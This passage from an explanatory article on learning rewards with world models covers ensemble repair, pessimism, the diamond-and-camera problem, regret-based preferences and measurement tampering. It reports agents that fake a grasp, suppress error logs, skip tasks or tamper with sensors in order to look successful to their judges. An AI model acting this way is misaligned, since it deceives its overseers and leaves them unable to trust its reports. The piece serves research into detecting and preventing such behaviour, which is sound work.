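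Repairing a world model that is already mostly right takes far fewer labels. RENEW trains an ensemble of three world models and requests labels mainly for states where their predictions differ. It generates several possible next states, has a labeller choose the most plausible, retrains the models on the answers and measures the disagreement again. In the main test, each model first learned a maze from 500 recorded transitions. The same program then supplied 1,600 labels in three rounds. The table shows the share of transitions that the models predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

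| Maze | Before repair | Questions about random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In the 10 × 10 maze, RENEW cut wrong predictions from 12.4% to 2.8%. In the two largest mazes, its advantage over random questions is small enough that it could be due to chance. Each time the program picked the best of four predictions, that choice counted as three labels, so 1,600 labels correspond to about 533 choices.

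Badly chosen questions can make a pretrained model less accurate. In Sokoban, 100,000 labels on random states raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while the same number chosen by RENEW lowered it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suspect that training on inaccurate imagined moves overwrote predictions that had been correct. But choosing questions by disagreement, as RENEW does, isn't always better. In two control tasks with continuous states, random questions worked better than RENEW's when each question compared two predictions. RENEW also had no clear advantage when the world model started from scratch, perhaps because the model was equally uncertain everywhere.

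The evidence for repair is still preliminary. No people took part, and each question concerned a single step in a very simple environment. The method targets errors that anyone would notice, such as an object passing through a wall, and would probably help less with a grip that slips by a millimetre. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted and how much they disagreed. They didn't train an agent in the repaired mazes, so it is unknown how much less it would exploit them. They also didn't test whether a few hundred more recorded transitions would have worked better than the 1,600 labels. If people gave such labels, the time they spent would count towards building the world model, separately from the time spent finding out what they want.

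### What reduces the damage

The simplest precaution is to keep imagined trajectories short. When Jiang and colleagues started every imagined attempt from the beginning, instead of starting some near the usual point of failure, the average success rate on two sets of simulated tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%, so shorter attempts helped modestly. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) instead makes long trajectories more reliable. It uses an ensemble of 100 world models, where earlier work used five, and layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a standard size. The paper reports that this normalisation significantly reduces the build-up of errors. How far an agent should plan therefore depends on how well its designers can control those errors.

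Another remedy is pessimism, which makes the agent avoid situations that the models haven't learned well. In its most common form, the agent plans with $\hat r - \lambda u$, where $u$ is the disagreement within an ensemble. Suppose the plan through the barrier has a predicted value of 10 and a disagreement of 6, while an ordinary plan has 4 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 1.5$, their scores become 1 and 3.25, so the planner chooses the ordinary plan. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe three well-known versions. MOPO subtracts a penalty like this one, MOReL ends an imagined trajectory when the disagreement gets too large, and COMBO lowers the estimated value of actions that the recordings don't cover, without measuring disagreement.

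For learning from preferences, the best evidence comes from Sim-OPRL, where pessimism was crucial. Ensembles also help against errors in the reward model. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, although one found that they did not eliminate reward hacking. A penalty can't catch a mistake that all the models share, and it can rule out behaviour that is good but unfamiliar. If the recordings come from a random driver, a strong penalty may keep the car from ever driving a fast, clean lap.

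Neither precaution gives the reward model human judgements of the behaviour it has led to. People have to provide these by labelling the optimised behaviour, as they do with ReQueST's high-reward queries. Gao and colleagues calculated that if designers split the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds and trained a new reward model on fresh labels for each, the final score would rise by $\beta d \ln k$. With the earlier numbers of $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $d = 4.5$, four rounds would add about 2.5 to a score of 1.8. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first, so each round would probably need about as many labels. Retraining in rounds would also leave in place the ordinary selection effect from the third column of the first table.

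Fixing errors in the dynamics requires new recordings, preferably of the improved policy. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, such recordings helped more than extra ones of the original policy, and the training curves suggest why. Before the team retrained the world model on the new recordings, the policy's success rate inside the world model kept rising while its success rate in the test environment (a conventional simulator) lagged behind. Afterwards, the two rates moved closer together. A growing gap is a useful warning of model exploitation, and designers can check for it by running a few real attempts during training.

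On the longest tasks, Jiang and colleagues' method, with its full set of precautions, raised the success rate from 13.8% to 35.8%. An earlier method called WMPO, which treats its world model as a faithful simulator, left the rate at 13.8%. Reinforcement learning directly in the test environment reached only 14.6% with the same budget of 2,500 attempts. So training with even an exploitable world model can make better use of scarce real experience than training without one.

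To make the new recordings, though, the designers have to run the optimised policy in the real world, including any behaviour it has learned from the world model's mistakes. If the task is putting a banana on a plate, a mistake only means one failed attempt, but in an arena with a cliff edge it could destroy the robot. In that arena, designers would need to rely on pessimism, or on people's judgements of realism, before the first real run.

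## Does the reward model learn what people want or what looks good to them?

Even if the world model predicts every frame correctly and the reward model predicts every human answer, people may approve of behaviour that they would reject if they knew more. OpenAI's researchers saw this when they trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then drew thick lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

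Comparisons always leave part of the reward undetermined, but here the labels also point in the wrong direction.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a general form of the problem. Its example is the two-stage pipeline with a video world model. An AI system operates a vault that holds a diamond. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the forecasts, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted video looks good.

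Suppose a thief covers the camera with a screen showing the diamond still in place, then takes the diamond. The predicted video would show nothing wrong. But to predict it, the predictor may have had to represent the screen internally, and perhaps also the diamond's absence. Knowledge that a network uses internally but doesn't show in its output is called latent knowledge. More cameras would make the trick harder, but a thief might tamper with all of them.

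An obvious solution is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People supply the correct answers when they are sure. The reporter could learn to translate what the predictor represents into an answer, or to predict what a person watching the video would believe.

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Would a person believe it is? | Human answer used in training |
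|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen | No | Yes | None, or a mistaken "yes" |

In the first two situations, both kinds of reporter give the right answer, so the training loss doesn't distinguish them. They differ only in the third, where people either can't give an answer or give the wrong one. When people give the wrong one, training favors the reporter that simulates human beliefs, because only that reporter matches their answer. Which reporter the designers get depends on which is easier for training to find, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't change that.

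### Remedies and counterexamples

ARC studied the problem by argument instead of experiment. One side proposed a way to train the reporter, and the other looked for a conceivable case in which that method would fail.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault and fool the people watching. The operator knows about the screen and can label the third situation correctly, so a reporter that simulates the watchers gets some answers wrong. But a reporter that simulates the operator fits all the labels and will still fail if the planner finds a trick the operator doesn't understand.

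Another AI system could explain such tricks to people, but producing explanations people can follow might take far more computation than training the predictor. ARC wants a method that adds little to the computation needed for training, because developers may otherwise skip it.

Other proposals leave the labels alone and penalise reporters with features that would be expected of a simulator.

| Penalise reporters that | Why this might help | Counterexample |
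|---|---|---|
| Are complex | A model of a person should be more complex than a translation | With a very complex predictor, the translation may be the more complex of the two |
| Need a lot of computation | A translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Translating may take longer than simulating a person |
| Depend on the end of the prediction | A simulator needs to know what the final video shows | If the thief disables the camera first, a simulator can answer before the theft happens |
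| Work with many predictors | A simulator depends mainly on people, so it should work with any predictor | A simulator can memorise its own predictor and give nonsense answers with others |
| Answer differently in nearly identical cases | A simulator reports a theft only when people can see it | A simulator can learn to look consistent |

ARC considered the last counterexample tentative. The counterexamples show that none of these methods is guaranteed to work, but not that the methods would usually fail. Penalizing complexity might work well for a network that represents diamonds and thieves much as people do.

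The hardest counterexamples involve a predictor that doesn't model the world in human concepts. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's. If the predictor tracks atoms, or something that has no human name, a reporter must identify the diamond from quantities that people can't interpret, and predicting what people will say may be easier.

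### When the judge sees only part of the state

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when training works perfectly but the judge has incomplete information. The judge sees observations $o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about which sequence of states $s$ produced them. The judge then values the observations at the average return under that belief:

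$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s).$$

Here $G(s)$ is the true return. Suppose the judge compares observations according to the Bradley–Terry model, and each state always produces the same observation. With unlimited comparisons, an ordinary reward model then learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant, instead of $G$, so an agent trained on it maximises how good its behaviour looks.

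In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that requires them. The agent earns 1 point for the drivers and another 10 for CUDA, but loses 5 points if it tries to install CUDA and fails. It can also suppress error messages, which raises the penalty for a failure to 6 because people dislike hidden errors. The judge sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either hid a failure or never tried to install it, and the judge has to estimate which happened. The table applies the paper's formulas to two cases that Lang and colleagues tested. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the judge assigns a 50% probability to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. In the second, it installs successfully 10% of the time, and the judge assigns a 90% probability.

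| After installing the drivers, the agent | Case 1: true return | Case 1: as judged | Case 2: true return | Case 2: as judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the judge values a silent log at 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, while a visible failure totals −4. Hiding errors therefore looks best to the judge, although it is worse than logging them, and it keeps looking best until the judge's suspicion exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the agent's policy looks better to the judge than the truly best policy does, and the judge overestimates it by more.

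In the second case, the agent should stop. But the suspicious judge takes a log with no output as a sign of a hidden failure, so the agent earns more approval by attempting an installation that will probably fail and logging the error. This is *overjustification*, in which a policy reduces the judge's underestimation of its return but earns less true return than the best policy.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must occur if the best-looking policies and the truly best policies don't overlap. The reasoning is short. A policy's apparent return $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals its true return $J$ plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate:

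$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar E^{+} - \bar E^{-}.$$

If a policy looks better to the judge than the truly best policy but has a lower true return, then $\bar E^{+} - \bar E^{-}$, the judge's overestimation minus its underestimation, must be larger for that policy than for the best one. This means the judge overestimates the policy more, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is called overjustification.

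An agent can also mislead a trusting judge by skipping a task. In another test, a successful installation of NumPy, a mathematics package, left no message in the log. When the judge was 90% confident that the lack of a message meant the installation had succeeded, the trained agent skipped the installation. At 10% confidence, the agent installed the package but printed a long log that the judge didn't want to read.

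These tests used a simulated judge and environments with only a handful of states. Lang and colleagues also cite 2024 studies by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which language models learned to deceive evaluators who had incomplete information or too little time.

If designers know what the judge believes, they can include those beliefs in the training loss. The reward model predicts the true return, and the designers average its predictions over the judge's beliefs before comparing them with the labels. This method produced the best policy in three of four tests, and ordinary training produced it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that test left the return ambiguous.

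The method failed in the first case from the table. The log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the labels determine only the average value of success with and without suppression. A reward model can therefore fit every label while giving a very high value to success with suppression, and comparing more such logs will not correct this.

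In practice, designers would also have to estimate the judge's beliefs, which vary from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided the feedback leaves no such ambiguity. They suggest modelling what people expect about a few features that matter to the reward, since nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complicated environment.

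### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

Lang and colleagues still assume that people compare total rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) question that assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because the scrape lowers the second clip's total and the crash hasn't happened yet. But most people would probably prefer the second.

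Knox and colleagues propose that people compare how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions. They call this departure *regret*. When chance plays no part, it is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward an agent can still earn from state $s$. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal three steps away. If it takes two steps towards the goal, its regret is −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0. If it takes two steps away, its regret is −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual Bradley–Terry model predicts a 50% chance of either answer. With regret in place of total reward, the model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first.

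To find out which model fits real answers better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a grid. The workers learned how many dollars each event would earn or cost, then compared pairs of clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 with regret, 0.62 with total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer the person gave. Regret did better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

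Both models led to near-optimal behaviour with about 180 or more preferences, but the regret model did so more often with roughly 18 to 90. The comparison included extra pairs that Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to help the total-reward model. Without those pairs, that model performed worse than an agent that moved at random.

Regret could also explain why the user in Kazantzidis and colleagues' harder racing game judged clips worse when the car was merely heading towards an obstacle. A reward model based on total reward has to assign a lower reward to the approach itself, whereas under the regret model the clip is worse because it ends with the car in a worse position.

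The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which they are less likely to do in unfamiliar tasks. It also requires $V^*$, which depends on the environment's dynamics. Knox and colleagues approximated $V^*$ using policies prepared in advance. A pretrained world model could provide the predictions needed to estimate $V^*$ in larger environments, but its errors would affect both how designers interpret the labels and how the agent plans.

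### Mistaking good decisions for reward

Most designers assume that people compare total rewards. If people actually compare regret, the network learns something else, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, explain. The training loss looks for any per-step score whose total over a clip predicts the answers. With regret-based answers, that score is the *optimal advantage*,

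$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes action $a$ and then acts as well as possible. The best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one.

In the racing example from the beginning, braking led to a total of 24.0, full gas to 10.3 and standing still to 0. If these were the only options, their advantages would be 0, −13.7 and −24.0. A planner that looked one step ahead chose full gas with the true reward, but it would brake with the advantages. So mistaking advantages for rewards can help. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. In their tests, agents also learned faster from it than from the true reward. They argue that planning is then unnecessary, since an agent could take the action with the highest advantage.

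However, a learned advantage is only approximate, and it has the same undetermined constant as any reward learned from equally long clips. If the learned advantages around a circle add up to a positive total, the agent will drive in that circle forever. If every circle has a negative total, the agent will end the episode even when continuing would be better.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, comparing agents that treated the learned advantage as a reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best circle's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Showing the judge clips that continue past the end of the episode, with no further reward, moved the best action's score closer to zero but didn't remove the problem.

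The mistake also undermines the separation between the world model and the reward model. The advantage of braking before a bend depends on how well the tyres grip. If designers switched to a world model for icy roads but kept the learned scores, the agent would still act partly on judgements about dry roads. A true reward for staying on the asphalt would still apply. Designers who plan to reuse either model should therefore check what their labellers are judging, or tell them to judge only outcomes.

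### What a pretrained world model changes

A world model may represent facts that the judge can't see. Christiano points out in the talk *Eliciting latent knowledge* that a video model may infer the positions and velocities of objects because this helps it predict the next frame. A cyclist who disappears behind a lorry may remain in the model's memory, since the cyclist will soon come back into view. Reddy and colleagues' reward model took the world model's memory as an input, so a similar one could take the hidden cyclist into account. But its labels might instead teach it to use that memory to predict whether a person would notice the cyclist.

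Training a model to predict recordings also doesn't guarantee that it represents the relevant fact. *core assumptions of elk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the problem is unsolvable unless the predictor represents the diamond in some way that corresponds to the human concept. If the thief's screen stays in place in every recording, the diamond's absence never affects a frame, so tracking the diamond doesn't improve the predictions. Designers could make the diamond's location useful for prediction by adding readings from a scale under it to the recordings, without collecting any more human judgements.

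Imagined clips can also show the judge less than real ones. A world model that compresses each image into 32 numbers may leave out a nail on the road. Someone can inspect the tyres after a real drive, but not after an imagined one. Even an accurate clip may show too little, as when one of the red blocks in Rahtz and colleagues' arena is out of view just behind the agent. A planner that searches thousands of imagined futures for the highest approval is then likely to pick some in which the harm happens out of view.

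Designers can respond by showing judges more. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many easily collected labels based on partial observations with a few harder-to-collect labels based on full information, much as in semi-supervised reinforcement learning. With a world model, designers could also extend a clip with a simulated inspection, such as someone lifting the rug after a cleaning robot has finished. This would help only if the training recordings included people lifting rugs and the world model still represented the mess underneath. Otherwise, it might predict a clean floor even when the mess was there.

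Judges could also question the agent about whatever the clip doesn't show. Lang and colleagues note that this would bring the judges closer to full information. But the judges would have to trust the answers, and a system whose answers were trained on human approval could again learn to say what people would believe.

Designers can check for this with tests in which they know the truth, such as a simulated vault where the program records where the diamond is. They could train a reporter on thefts that people can see, then count how many hidden thefts it detects, because a reporter that only predicts human beliefs would miss them. The thief's use of the screen is an example of *measurement tampering*, which means making sensors or other measurements indicate success when the real outcome is bad.

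*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) argues that researchers can do much of this work with current AI systems. It recommends building better benchmarks, improving detection techniques and training policies so that researchers can measure success more directly. Policy training matters especially for planners, because a reporter may recognise tampering in a fixed set of clips but miss it in clips a planner has selected for approval.

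A test like this can include only the tricks its designers have thought of, and the vault's human operator has the same limitation. A good score is therefore weaker evidence about a planner that can find other tricks.
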